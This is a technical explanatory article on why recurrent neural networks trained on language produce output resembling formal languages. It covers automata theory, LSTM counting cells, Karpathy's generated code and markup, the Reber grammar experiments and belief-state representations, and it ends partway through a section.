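# Why recurrent neural networks trained on language produce output resembling formal languages

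## Recurrent networks, formal languages and automata

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. A formal language is a set of strings defined by exact rules, such as all correctly matched strings of brackets, or all programs that a C compiler will parse. Developers usually train a recurrent network on text only to predict the next character or word, without giving it explicit grammar rules. Yet by 2015 such networks had written nearly valid XML, LaTeX and C. Small networks trained on artificial sequences also often behave like automata, the abstract machines that define those sequences.

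Researchers have offered four explanations, and more than one may be true. Predicting structured text accurately may require tracking its structure. Training may make a network treat more and more string beginnings alike, until it works as a finite-state machine. The units of a recurrent network may happen to suit counting and shallow nesting. Or short-range statistics may produce most of the resemblance to formal languages. Judging between these explanations requires some vocabulary from machine learning and the theory of computation.

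### Reading, predicting and writing text

Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, trace the simplest recurrent network to work by Jeffrey Elman in 1990. Leaving out a constant term, its update is

h_t = tanh(W h_(t−1) + U x_t)

Here x_t is a vector representing the symbol at step t, often all zeros except for a 1 in the position assigned to that symbol, and h_(t−1) is the hidden state from the previous step. W and U are matrices of weights that are set during training and then stay the same at every step. The function tanh maps each number into the range between −1 and 1. Earlier text can affect step t only through h_(t−1), so a vector of fixed length, say 100 numbers, must represent a history of any length.

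To predict the next symbol, the network multiplies its hidden state by one more matrix, which yields a score for every symbol in the alphabet. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum (Bollig, 2026, *Verification of Neural Networks*). The probabilities add up to 1 and none is exactly zero, so even an excellent model of C assigns a small probability to a stray closing brace.

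Simple networks learn poorly across long gaps, because the error signal that training sends back through the steps tends to shrink or explode on the way. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the LSTM, short for long short-term memory, in 1997 to deal with this. An LSTM has an additional vector, the memory cell c_t, with the update

c_t = f_t c_(t−1) + i_t g_t

where the multiplication goes entry by entry. The vector g_t holds candidate new content, with entries between −1 and 1. The forget gate f_t has entries between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old cell survives. The input gate i_t sets how much of the candidate enters. An output gate o_t controls how much of the cell shows in the rest of the network, through h_t = o_t tanh(c_t). The network computes all three gates afresh at each step from the current symbol and the previous h, so what it keeps can depend on what it is reading.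 Since c_t also travels from step to step, an LSTM's hidden state in the full sense is the pair of h_t and c_t.

The addition in the cell update lets the cell keep a count. If the forget and input gates both stay at 1, and the candidate is 1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one, the cell goes up or down by one at each bracket and so tracks how many are open. In the simple network, tanh squeezes the running total back into a narrow range at every step, which makes an open-ended count hard to hold.

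Training runs the network over real text and compares its prediction at each position with the symbol that actually follows. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to that symbol, averaged over the text. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of one hundredth gives about 6.6 bits. Gradient descent then changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss. Cotterell and colleagues prove that minimising this loss is the same as maximising the probability of the training text under the model. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) states that the expected loss, multiplied by the length of the document, equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's distribution lies from the true one, plus a constant that depends on the source. The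 expected loss is therefore lowest only when the model's probabilities match the source's, and a grammatical rule affects the loss only through the probabilities it changes.

Training also penalizes a model heavily for giving almost no probability to something that occurs, and much less for spreading a little probability over strings that never occur. Cotterell and colleagues point out that models trained this way assign some probability to gibberish.

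To generate text by sampling, a recurrent network draws a symbol at random according to its predicted probabilities, takes that symbol as its next input, and repeats until it draws an end-of-string marker. The context is always real text during training, but during sampling it is the network's own output. An early mistake can therefore produce a context unlike anything in training, and errors can compound from there. This makes generating a long, nearly valid program harder than scoring well on single predictions.

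### Languages and the machines that recognise them

In the theory of computation, an alphabet is a finite set of symbols, a string is a finite sequence of those symbols, and a language is any set of strings, whether or not they mean anything. A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states, one of which is the start state. It reads a string one symbol at a time, and a fixed rule determines the next state from the current state and symbol. Some states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a string if it is in one of them after the last symbol. A language is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly the strings in it.

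Parity is the standard small example, and van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, built their study of how networks learn algorithms around it. The language contains every string of 0s and 1s with an odd number of 1s. Two states, Even and Odd, suffice. A 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it alone. On the string 10110 the automaton runs as follows:

| Symbol read | (start) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
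|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Even | Odd | Odd | Even | Odd | Odd |

The machine ends in Odd and correctly accepts the string, which has three 1s. It stores only whether the number of 1s read so far is odd or even, not the number itself, so one bit is enough for strings of any length.

Recognizing matched brackets nested to any depth takes more than a finite automaton. A counter machine is a finite automaton with added integer counters that it can raise, lower and test for zero. For a single kind of bracket, one counter is enough. The machine adds one for "(", subtracts one for ")", rejects if the count falls below zero, and accepts if it ends at zero. On "(()())" the counter reads 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0, and the machine accepts. On "())(" it reads 1, 0, −1, and the machine rejects at the third symbol, although the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones.

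When there are two kinds of bracket, counting each kind separately misses some mismatches. In ([)], both counts stay at or above zero and end at zero, yet the brackets cross. A machine can detect this with a stack, a pile of symbols on which it can read, add or remove only the top one. It adds each opening bracket to the stack, and at each closing bracket it checks that the top symbol is of the same kind and removes it. It rejects ([)] because ")" arrives while "[" is on top. The set of correctly matched strings is called a Dyck language or, more plainly, a nested-bracket language. XML tags and the braces and parentheses of C follow this pattern.

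In 1956, the linguist Noam Chomsky sorted languages into classes by the grammar needed to generate them. Each class corresponds to a type of machine that can recognize it. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) use this hierarchy to rank tasks for neural networks in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*. Counter languages are a later addition to the hierarchy.

| Class | Machine | Memory | Example |
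|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Finite automaton | Current state only | Odd number of 1s |
| Counter | Counter machine | State and counters | One kind of bracket |
| Context-free | Pushdown automaton | State and a stack | Several kinds of bracket; palindromes |
| Context-sensitive | Linear bounded automaton | State and a bounded tape | Any word written twice |
| Recursively enumerable | Turing machine | State and an endless tape | Descriptions of programs that halt |

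Each of Chomsky's four classes contains the ones above it in the table. The counter languages in the table include all regular languages and lie within the context-sensitive class, as Delétang and colleagues note. They overlap with the context-free languages, but neither class contains the other. For example, two counters can check for a run of a's followed by equally long runs of b's and c's, which a single stack cannot do.

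Nested brackets are a common test case partly for a theoretical reason. Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger showed in 1959 that every context-free language can be obtained from a nested-bracket language by filtering its strings through a finite automaton and then relabelling or erasing symbols. If the nesting depth is limited, however, a finite automaton can recognise nested brackets by itself. With one kind of bracket and a maximum depth of three, it needs four states to count the open brackets from 0 to 3, and a fifth for failure. With two kinds of bracket and the same limit, the stack of open brackets can have only fifteen different contents, so a finite automaton is still enough. Real text rarely nests deeply, so a network can do well on it without anything like an unbounded stack.

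### Equivalent prefixes

A prefix is the beginning of a string. Two prefixes are equivalent if exactly the same continuations complete them to strings in the language. For parity, 1, 10 and 111 are equivalent, because each needs an even number of more 1s. The prefix 11 is equivalent to the empty string, since both need an odd number. Every prefix falls into one of these two classes.

John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s that a language is regular exactly when it has finitely many such classes, and that its smallest deterministic automaton has one state per class. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020), a thesis on recovering automata from recurrent networks, uses this correspondence as its working definition of a state, treating two prefixes as equivalent if they lead to the same state of the smallest automaton. Parity has two classes,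 so the two-state machine in the table above is the smallest possible.

The theorem also shows why no finite automaton handles unlimited brackets. The prefixes (, (( and ((( each need a different number of closing brackets, so continuing the series gives infinitely many inequivalent prefixes. A similar argument shows that a stack can do things counters can't. With two kinds of bracket, there are 2^n possible prefixes of n opening brackets, and no two are equivalent because each needs a different sequence of closing brackets. If a machine has a fixed number of counters and changes each by a bounded amount per symbol, the number of settings it can reach grows only polynomially with n. For large enough n, two inequivalent prefixes must therefore leave the machine in the same setting, and it will give the wrong answer for some continuation of one of them.

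The same reasoning applies to recurrent networks. Van Rossem and Saxe observe that if two prefixes produce exactly the same hidden state, any given continuation will lead both to the same later states and outputs. Merging two prefixes is therefore harmless if they are equivalent, but otherwise it guarantees an error on some continuation. A network that keeps equivalent prefixes apart can still be right everywhere, but it has to get the same behaviour right separately for each of them.

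### Automata with probabilities

A probabilistic automaton gives every string a probability, as a language model does, whereas an ordinary automaton only accepts or rejects strings. Each state has a probability for every transition out of it and a probability of stopping, and these add up to 1. The probability of a path is the product of its transition probabilities and the stopping probability of its last state. The probability of a string is the sum of the probabilities of all paths that spell it.

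Parity can again serve as the example. Let the Even state emit 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each and never stop. Let the Odd state emit 0 or 1 with probability 1/4 each and stop with probability 1/2. The string 10110 then has probability

1/2 × 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/512

and any string with an even number of 1s has probability zero. A recurrent language model computes string probabilities in the same way, multiplying its successive next-symbol probabilities and finally the probability of the end marker. In this setting equivalent prefixes must allow the same continuations with the same probabilities.

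An n-gram model, which predicts from a fixed number of preceding symbols, is a special case whose states are the most recent symbols. It fails on the parity source because a long enough run of 0s fills its window, leaving no information about whether the string may stop.

Cotterell and colleagues prove that Elman networks whose units output only 0 or 1 can define exactly the same distributions over strings as probabilistic automata with a single possible path per string. The proof allows infinite weights so that probabilities can be zero. A network with D units has at most 2^D settings of those units, and each setting becomes a state of the automaton. Conversely, an automaton can be converted into a network with one unit for each pair of a state and a symbol, which gives four units for parity. The unit for "now Odd, having just read a 1" adds the previous outputs of the two Even units to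 the input for 1, and switches on only if the sum exceeds 1. The other three units work the same way.

That theorem covers what weights could do if chosen by hand. At the opposite extreme, with unlimited precision and computing time, Elman networks can simulate any Turing machine. Neither result establishes which weights gradient descent finds.

### Well-formed output, rule-following and internal automata

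Discussions of the subject easily confuse three claims that each need a different kind of evidence: that a network's output looks well formed, that the network follows the rule, and that the network contains an automaton.

Well-formed output is the easiest to obtain. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical version of Connect-4 in which players drop disks into a grid of seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A move is illegal only if its column is full. A model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

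A model that follows the rule must be right after every prefix, including prefixes that are longer, more deeply nested or more unusual than any in training. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the whole language if it allows exactly the valid next symbols after every valid prefix. A model that is only nearly right may not have recovered it. The researchers trained transformers, which look back over all the preceding text at once instead of carrying a hidden state, on taxi routes through Manhattan. The predicted next turn was legal almost 100% of the time, but the street map implied by the routes included streets with physically impossible orientations, and route-finding broke down when the models were forced to take detours.

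Their results on the board game Othello are starker. A transformer trained on championship games and another trained on synthetic games both produced only legal games without interference. When the researchers replaced a model's move with a random legal one 10% of the time, the model trained on synthetic games still produced legal games in 97% of cases, but the championship model did so in only 5%. Recurrent networks may behave differently, but for them too, a high rate of valid symbols on familiar text is weak evidence that the model has learned the rule.

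The claim that a network contains an automaton concerns its internal workings. In the correspondence laid out by *Formal Abstractions of Neural Sequence Models* (Weiss, 2021), the network's hidden states act as the automaton's states, the initial hidden state is the start state, and the output layer accepts or rejects. For this to be more than an analogy, the hidden states have to fall into groups, and each symbol has to send all members of a group to the same next group. A network can follow a rule without meeting this condition. For example, a network that kept an exact count of 1s and then checked whether the total was odd would compute parity correctly without containing a two-state automaton. A network can also contain an automaton for the wrong language, such as one that tracks only the latest symbol.

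Every recurrent network on a real computer is trivially a finite automaton, because the computer stores each number with limited precision. A hundred units at 32 bits each allow up to 2^3200 hidden states, far too many to explain anything. Calling a network a finite automaton is informative only when the automaton is small and its states correspond to the classes of equivalent prefixes.

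## What text-trained networks wrote, and what was found inside them

The best-known examples of the resemblance come from networks with millions of weights, trained on ordinary text. In an early example, *Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Martens and Hinton (2011) used a variant of the simple recurrent network in which each input character selects its own matrix for updating the hidden state. They trained a separate 1,500-unit network on each of three collections of about 100 MB: Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles and machine learning papers. They had stripped the markup from the Wikipedia text, so most of the remaining brackets were part of the prose. The networks usually balanced parentheses and quotation marks in their samples, over distances of about 30 characters.

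Sutskever and colleagues ran a more telling test with citations. In academic papers, a citation that starts with a bracket usually continues with a comma and a year, as in "(Smith et al., 2003)". Without the opening bracket, the year gets its own brackets. They gave the network two beginnings, "(ABC et al" and "ABC et al". The first never occurs in the training papers, yet the network completed it with a comma, a year and a closing bracket. It completed the second with a year in brackets. An n-gram model can do this only if the exact string is in its training data. Otherwise it falls back on a shorter context such as "et al", which leaves out the bracket. The network treated a prefix with a new name as equivalent to prefixes with names from the training data, but distinguished two prefixes that differ only in their first character. Sutskever and colleagues call the effect extremely robust,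 though they print only four completions.

On Wikipedia, the network's loss was 1.60 bits per character. The sequence memoizer, a statistical model that looks for exact matches of the current context in earlier text, scored 1.66, and PAQ, a compression program that mixes many kinds of context, scored 1.51. Of the three, only the network responded to the opening bracket in the citation test, although PAQ had the lowest average loss, so average loss is a poor guide to whether a model follows structure.

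### Generated XML, LaTeX and C

Four years later, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Karpathy, 2015), a widely read blog post, extended the observation from prose to markup and code. Karpathy trained LSTMs to predict the next character of several large files, including 96 MB of Wikipedia with its markup left in, the 16 MB LaTeX source of a book on algebraic geometry, and 474 MB of C code from the Linux repository. The LSTMs trained on the C code had three layers and about 10 million weights. He gives no sizes for the Wikipedia and LaTeX networks, but a two-layer LSTM he trained on a much smaller file of essays had about 3.5 million.

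The Wikipedia network sometimes produced a whole page record in XML. In the sample Karpathy prints, a page contains a revision, which contains a contributor, which contains a username, and all the tags close in the right order. The timestamp and identification numbers are invented. But the tags nest only four deep, and every article in the Wikipedia download has nearly the same tag structure. A small finite automaton could produce such a record, so the sample is no evidence that the network could nest tags in combinations absent from its training data.

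The LaTeX almost compiled, and after Karpathy and a colleague, Justin Johnson, fixed a few errors by hand, it produced pages that look like real mathematics, with lemmas, proofs and even a proof marked as omitted. An unedited sample contains errors of this kind. The network opened a proof environment but closed it as a lemma, and it never closed a numbered list. The dollar signs around formulas and the braces around arguments, which open and close within a few characters, all match in the same sample. Karpathy says the network closed the proof wrongly because the opening was too far back, and the hidden state no longer held the type of environment. He reports that such errors became less common with larger and better models, but gives no counts.

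The C code has comments, loops, pointer notation and sensible indentation. Karpathy says the network opens and closes brackets correctly, but in his own samples one call to the kernel's print function has an extra closing parenthesis and another function call never closes. Mistakes with names are much more frequent. The network used undeclared variables and declared others that it never used. It also wrote two void functions that return values, although void functions should return nothing.

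These errors break different kinds of rule. A mismatched environment or parenthesis is a nesting error, which a machine with a stack would avoid. An undeclared variable passes a parser, which checks only how the symbols are arranged, but fails a later check that each name matches an earlier declaration. Matching arbitrary names this way resembles recognising a word written twice, a pattern that no context-free grammar can describe. The networks came closest to the formal language where its rules require little memory.

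It is hard to tell from Karpathy's post how often the output was fully valid, because he chose the excerpts and, although he also published long samples, did not count errors. The rate would also depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely characters. Lower temperatures give fewer mistakes but more repetition.

Cummins, Petoumenos and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Benchmarks for Predictive Modeling*, later trained a similar network, a three-layer character-level LSTM with 17 million weights, on OpenCL, a C-like language often used to program graphics processors. They made the task easier than Karpathy's by keeping only code that compiled, removing comments, enforcing a single layout style, and renaming variables and functions a, b, c and so on in order of appearance. They report that human developers struggled to tell the generated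 programs from hand-written ones. But when Tsimpourlas, Petoumenos and colleagues (2022) compared this generator with a newer one of their own in *BenchPress*, only 2.33% of the older generator's samples compiled. The longest sample that compiled had 8 lines and 102 tokens (words, names and symbols).

Tsimpourlas and colleagues attribute the low rate to length, since each additional token could be illegal. If each token independently had a 99% chance of being legal, a program of 102 tokens would be fully legal about 36% of the time, and one of 400 tokens less than 2% of the time.

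### Comparison with a window of twenty characters

Plausible samples don't show how much of the preceding text a network uses. Yoav Goldberg, a computational linguist, soon replied to Karpathy's post with n-gram models that also wrote passable Shakespeare. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) compared n-gram models and recurrent networks quantitatively. They trained n-gram models that use 1 to 20 preceding characters, along with simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs (gated recurrent units, a simplified relative of the LSTM). The training texts were *War and Peace*, which has 3.3 million characters and almost no markup, and 6.2 million characters of Linux kernel code. The table gives the loss on text held back from training.

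| Model | *War and Peace* | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|
| n-gram, 1 preceding character | 2.399 | 2.702 |
| n-gram, 5 preceding characters | 1.232 | 1.097 |
| n-gram, 9 preceding characters | 1.194 | 0.933 |
| n-gram, 20 preceding characters | 1.195 | 0.889 |
| Best simple recurrent network | 1.239 | 1.116 |
| Best LSTM | 1.082 | 0.840 |
| Best GRU | 1.077 | 0.829 |

On kernel code, the best LSTM had a loss of 0.840, compared with 0.889 for the 20-character n-gram model. The largest network files took up 11 MB, while the n-gram model took up 3 GB. On the novel, the n-gram models did not improve with windows longer than seven characters, and the LSTM reached a clearly lower loss.

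The average lead on code is nevertheless small. If the losses use natural logarithms, as their size suggests, the lead amounts to raising the typical probability of the correct character (the geometric mean) from about 41% to about 43%. Only LSTMs and GRUs with at least two layers and about 1.3 million weights, the largest size, beat the 20-character model on code. The simple recurrent networks, which have no results at that size, did worse on both texts than an n-gram model with five characters of context. Karpathy and colleagues regard the overall losses as weak evidence that the networks used context beyond 20 characters, because the n-gram models relied on a smoothing method designed for words.

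The per-character results give stronger evidence. On kernel code, the LSTM's ten largest gains over the 20-character n-gram model include those on the closing brace, parenthesis and square bracket, the semicolon, the tab and the space. The n-gram model did better on certain capital letters and digits. On *War and Peace*, the LSTM gained most on the carriage return that ends each line. Lines in that file are about 70 characters long, so the previous line break is usually too far back to fall within the n-gram model's 20 characters.

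In C, a closing brace can come hundreds of characters after its opening brace, so Karpathy and colleagues used braces to test how distance affected each model's predictions. They grouped the closing braces in the test text by distance and averaged the probability that each model gave them. Up to 20 characters, where the opening brace was still inside the n-gram model's window, the LSTM was only slightly ahead. Beyond that, the n-gram model stayed roughly constant, as expected of a model guessing from local cues, and the LSTM's lead grew until the distance reached about 60 characters. Both versions of the paper give that figure, but they differ on what happened at longer distances. According to the 2015 version, the lead slowly shrank. In the workshop version, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2016) describe it as roughly constant and suggest that the LSTM had trouble keeping track of braces over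 longer distances.

This is good evidence that the LSTM used information from outside a 20-character window, but weaker evidence that it matched braces as a stack would. The test grouped braces by distance rather than nesting depth, and it covered only places where a closing brace was correct. In well-indented C, a closing brace comes with a drop in indentation, so a network could predict many braces from the layout without matching each to its opening brace.

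### Cells for quotes, line length and indentation

Karpathy and colleagues also looked for this information inside the networks. They coloured each character of a text by the value of a single memory cell as the LSTM read it, and searched for cells whose colours followed a recognisable pattern. One cell started each line at a high value and fell gradually until the next line break, which provides the information required to predict where lines end. Others switched on inside quotation marks, comments, or the parentheses after an "if". Another cell's value grew with the indentation of the code. In his blog post, Karpathy describes similar cells in the Wikipedia network, including one that was active inside web addresses and another inside the double square brackets of a link. The link cell switched on only after the second bracket, so something else in the network had to register the first.

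A quotation cell behaves like a two-state automaton, and the line cell like a counter that resets at each line break. An indentation cell indicates approximate nesting depth but, unlike a stack, does not record which kinds of bracket are open.

One quotation cell kept its value through a passage of about 230 characters, even though training sent the error signal back through at most 100 characters, so no single correction could link a closing quotation mark to an opening one 230 characters earlier. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells form on shorter quotations and then also work on longer ones. The LSTM's equations make this plausible. If the forget gate stays close to 1 and nothing new enters the cell, the same weights preserve its value over 50 characters or 230. But unless the network refreshed the value along the way, a cell with a constant gate of 0.99 would keep only about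 10% of it after 230 steps, and keeping half would require a gate of about 0.997. The researchers found several cells whose forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, and describe them as nearly perfect integrators.

How much these cells explain is less certain. Karpathy estimated that about 5% of cells had learned something interesting and interpretable, and that a large share did nothing he could interpret. He gives no criterion, and calls many of his conclusions "slightly hand-wavy" because a network spreads its information over many cells. The cells in the paper come from the best LSTM for each text, which had several hundred cells, so some will follow a pattern in a given passage by coincidence. Coincidence is unlikely to explain a cell that holds steady through a 230-character quotation, but such a cell might still respond to something that accompanies quotation marks, such as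 the vocabulary of dialogue.

The researchers also did not test whether the networks relied on these cells. They could have switched a cell off, or overwritten its value, and checked whether the network got worse at predicting closing quotation marks, as others later did with single units in networks trained on natural language. Without such a test, a quotation cell shows that the information is present in the network, but the prediction may depend on other cells that carry the same information.

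Thomas (2025) rebuilt the original experiment in *Revisiting Karpathy’s 'The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks'* and got similar output. In one sample from the new LSTM, which was trained on Shakespeare, a stage direction opens with `[_` and closes with `_]` about 70 characters later. Thomas did not examine the LSTM's cells.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial transformer language model, breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model keeps a character count, as the LSTM did, but not in any single cell. The count is represented by position along a curve in a multidimensional space, and different features of the model are active over different stretches of the curve. The paper compares these features to place cells, neurons that each fire when an animal is in a particular location. If recurrent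 networks also store counts this way, searching one cell at a time would miss most of them, and the 5% figure would be a poor measure of how much structure a network tracks.

*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, reports a causal test that the LSTM study lacked. The researchers trained a small transformer to predict line breaks in synthetic text and removed the part of its activity that represents the character count. Early in training, the removal made no difference. The count formed abruptly when the line-break predictions became accurate, and its influence on the task grew as training continued. Both results show that training on next-symbol prediction can produce a character counter in a network without recurrent memory cells. They don't show how an LSTM counts, because transformers can look back at the whole line.

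### The order of learning

The LSTMs learned short-range patterns first. Karpathy sampled from a network at intervals while it trained on *War and Peace*. After 100 updates it produced groups of jumbled letters separated by spaces. By 300 it had begun to use quotation marks and full stops, by 500 it could spell the shortest common words, and by about 2,000 it was writing mostly correct words and names. Themes spanning several words came much later.

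Karpathy and colleagues measured the same progression by comparing the LSTM's predictions with those of non-recurrent networks given only the last one, two, three or four characters. Over the first three passes through the training text, the LSTM's predictions were closest first to those of the one-character network, then to those of the two-, three- and four-character networks in turn. Early in training, then, an LSTM behaves much like an n-gram model with a growing window. The comparison stops at four characters, which is too short to show when the network begins to track quotations or braces.

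Many of the errors that remained after training were short-range too. On *War and Peace*, the best LSTM gave the correct character a probability below one half at 42% of positions. For 18% of these errors, at least one n-gram model with a window of up to nine characters gave the correct character a probability above one half. Another 6% were in words that had appeared recently in the text. If the LSTM failed to predict the name "Mary" the first time, it almost always failed in the same way the second time. The undeclared variables in the generated C may have a similar cause, since reusing a name requires a record of its letters, while remembering that a quotation is open takes only one bit.

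Enlarging the network mainly improved its short-range predictions. An LSTM with about 50,000 weights made some 44,000 more errors on the same text than the best one, which had 26 times as many weights. Errors that a short-window n-gram model could have corrected made up 81% of the difference. Karpathy and colleagues concluded that reducing longer-range errors might require new architectures and not just larger networks. They broke down the errors this way only for the novel, which has little nested structure. For markup, there is only Karpathy's remark that larger models left fewer LaTeX environments mismatched or unclosed.

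## The view that accurate prediction requires the structure

In code and markup, what may come next often depends on how many braces are open, which tag has to close first, or whether a comment has ended. According to the first explanation, a recurrent network learns to track these things because it cannot predict the text well otherwise. Ignoring the rules of code or markup raises the loss, so nobody needs to supply them. The explanation also covers the network's output, because if the network's probabilities matched those of the source exactly, strings sampled from it would be as well formed as strings from the source.

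### From equal hidden states to equal futures

If two prefixes x and y share a hidden state, then xz and yz also share one for every continuation z, so the network gives z the same probability after x as after y. If the two prefixes are not equivalent, that probability is wrong for some z after at least one of them. A perfect predictor must therefore give different hidden states to any two prefixes that are not equivalent. Only a perfect predictor reaches the lowest possible expected loss, so training that fully succeeded would have to produce this separation.

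The training loss at each step measures only how well the network predicts the next symbol, but predicting every symbol well can require remembering information that is not useful until later. For example, a source might repeatedly emit two random bits and then a third bit, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. A network that forgot the first bit would predict the second just as well, but it could only guess the third. In *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series*, Shalizi, Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that if a set of states predicts the next symbol as well as possible, and the current state and next symbol together determine the following state, then those states also predict the entire future as well as possible. The proof works by repeatedly predicting a symbol, updating the state and predicting again.

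### The even process

The even process, a two-state source of 0s and 1s, shows what a perfect predictor has to track. It always produces an even number of 1s between consecutive 0s. In state A, it either emits 0 and stays in A or emits 1 and moves to B, each with probability 1/2. In state B, it always emits 1 and returns to A.

An observer sees the symbols but not the states, and can do no better than keep a belief state, which is the probability of each state given the symbols read so far. In the long run the source spends two thirds of its time in A, so an observer who starts watching at a random moment begins with probabilities (2/3, 1/3) for A and B.

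To update the belief, the observer multiplies the probability of each state by the chance that it emits the observed symbol, assigns the result to the state that follows, and rescales so that the total is 1. If the first symbol is a 1, state A contributes 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 to B, and state B contributes 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 to A. After rescaling, the belief is (1/2, 1/2). A second 1 moves 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 to B and 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 to A, which rescales to (2/3, 1/3), the starting belief. The belief alternates between these two values as long as only 1s arrive. After the first 0, the observer knows that the source is in A, because only A can emit a 0 and the source then stays in A.

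| Symbol read | Belief in (A, B) | Probability that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | (2/3, 1/3) | 2/3 |
| 1 | (1/2, 1/2) | 3/4 |
| 1 | (2/3, 1/3) | 2/3 |
| 1 | (1/2, 1/2) | 3/4 |
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1/2 |
| 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1/2 |

The source has two states, but its prefixes fall into four classes, so a perfect recurrent predictor needs at least four hidden states to distinguish them. *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) describes two of the four classes as transient, because the observer leaves them permanently at the first 0, and the other two as recurrent.

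No n-gram model predicts this source perfectly. As with parity, a long enough run of one symbol fills the model's window, which then doesn't show whether the run's length is odd or even. With a window of 20 symbols, the model's best estimate of the probability of 1 is then 2/3, when the correct value is either 1/2 or 1. *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part II* (2017) shows that the excess loss from a limited window decays exponentially with the window's length but never reaches zero. In the version described here, the excess loss halves with every two symbols added to the window.

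That decay also limits what the example can prove about trained networks. A 20-symbol model's loss is only about 0.00025 bits per symbol above the unavoidable minimum of 0.67 bits. Text sampled from it would contain a block of odd length only about once in 7,700 symbols, so the model would appear to follow the rule almost perfectly even though it cannot represent it.

Short-range statistics can still be enough to discover the rule. Shalizi and colleagues simulated 10,000 symbols of the even process and counted strings of up to four symbols. Their algorithm groups histories that have the same next-symbol statistics, and splits a group if the same symbol would send its members to different groups. It recovered both states, with transition probabilities of 0.497, 0.503 and 1.000. It obtained the rule for blocks of any length by requiring each group to have a single successor for each symbol.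 A recurrent network also has a fixed update rule, unlike an n-gram model with separate entries for every context, but its equations do not force it to use so few states.

### The Reber grammar

In *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989) ran an early test of whether a trained network would arrive at the states of a known automaton. They used a small grammar that the psychologist Arthur Reber had designed to study human learning. Each of its five letters appears at two places in the grammar, with different successors, so predicting the next letter requires more than the current one. They trained a simple recurrent network with only three hidden units on 60,000 random strings from the grammar, averaging seven letters. Training adjusted the weights at each letter without sending the error back to earlier steps.

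The researchers counted a letter as predicted if its output unit had an activation above 0.3, and a string as accepted if the network had predicted every letter in it. On 70,000 random strings, of which 0.3% were grammatical, the network made no mistakes. It also accepted all 20,000 strings generated from the grammar. On specially built strings of more than 100 letters, it predicted every legal successor at each step and no illegal ones.

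The random strings are a weaker test than their number suggests. Only two of the six possible first symbols are legal, so about two thirds of the strings break the grammar at the first symbol, and few get far enough to test the network's memory. The long strings are more convincing, because the network had to track its position in the grammar at every symbol.

Cleeremans and colleagues then recorded the hidden states and grouped them by similarity. The groups matched the nodes of the grammar, which are the states of its automaton, regardless of which letter the network had just read. Within each group, though, the hidden states still differed according to the path that had led there, which a finite automaton does not record. At the final node, for example, strings ending in VV, PS and SXS formed separate subgroups.

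The match also depended on the size of the network. *Graded State Machines* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1991), a fuller account, describes a network with 15 hidden units that performed as well after only 20,000 strings, but whose hidden states did not fall into groups that matched the grammar's nodes. The paper calls the close match in the three-unit network the exception rather than the rule, and attributes it to the shortage of units, which left no room for information about the path.

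Extra information about the path can be useful for prediction. When Cleeremans and colleagues limited strings to eight letters, the letters that could legally come next also depended on how many had come before. A 15-unit network trained on 21 of the 43 possible strings learned to allow two successors after one six-letter sequence, but only one after a similar seven-letter sequence. The network had learned to distinguish prefixes that were equivalent in the original grammar but not under the length limit.

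In a third experiment, a network failed to keep information that a perfect predictor would need. In a larger grammar, the last letter of each string depended on the first, and the same small grammar generated everything in between. After 2.4 million letters of training, a 15-unit network still predicted both possible last letters equally, whatever the first letter had been. Remembering the first letter would have removed all uncertainty about the last, but it would not have helped predict the letters in between, and the training method sent no error signal back across them.

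The researchers then gave the transitions in the middle section slightly different probabilities depending on the first letter. On strings without this bias, the retrained network predicted the last letter correctly 66.9% of the time, chose the wrong letter 11.3% of the time and showed no clear preference in the rest. Its accuracy fell to chance when seven letters separated the first and last letters. A perfect predictor needs the first letter in both versions of the task, but training rewarded remembering it at every step only in the biased version, so the demands of prediction do not by themselves determine what a network learns.

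### Belief states inside trained networks

The Reber experiment tested for a finite set of states, but for many simple sources, an observer's possible beliefs about the current state don't form a finite set. The Mess3 process, for example, has three states and emits three symbols, but the symbols never reveal the state for certain, and different prefixes lead to infinitely many different beliefs. These beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about each state. The separation argument then predicts that a network will track a continuous quantity rather than the states of a small automaton.

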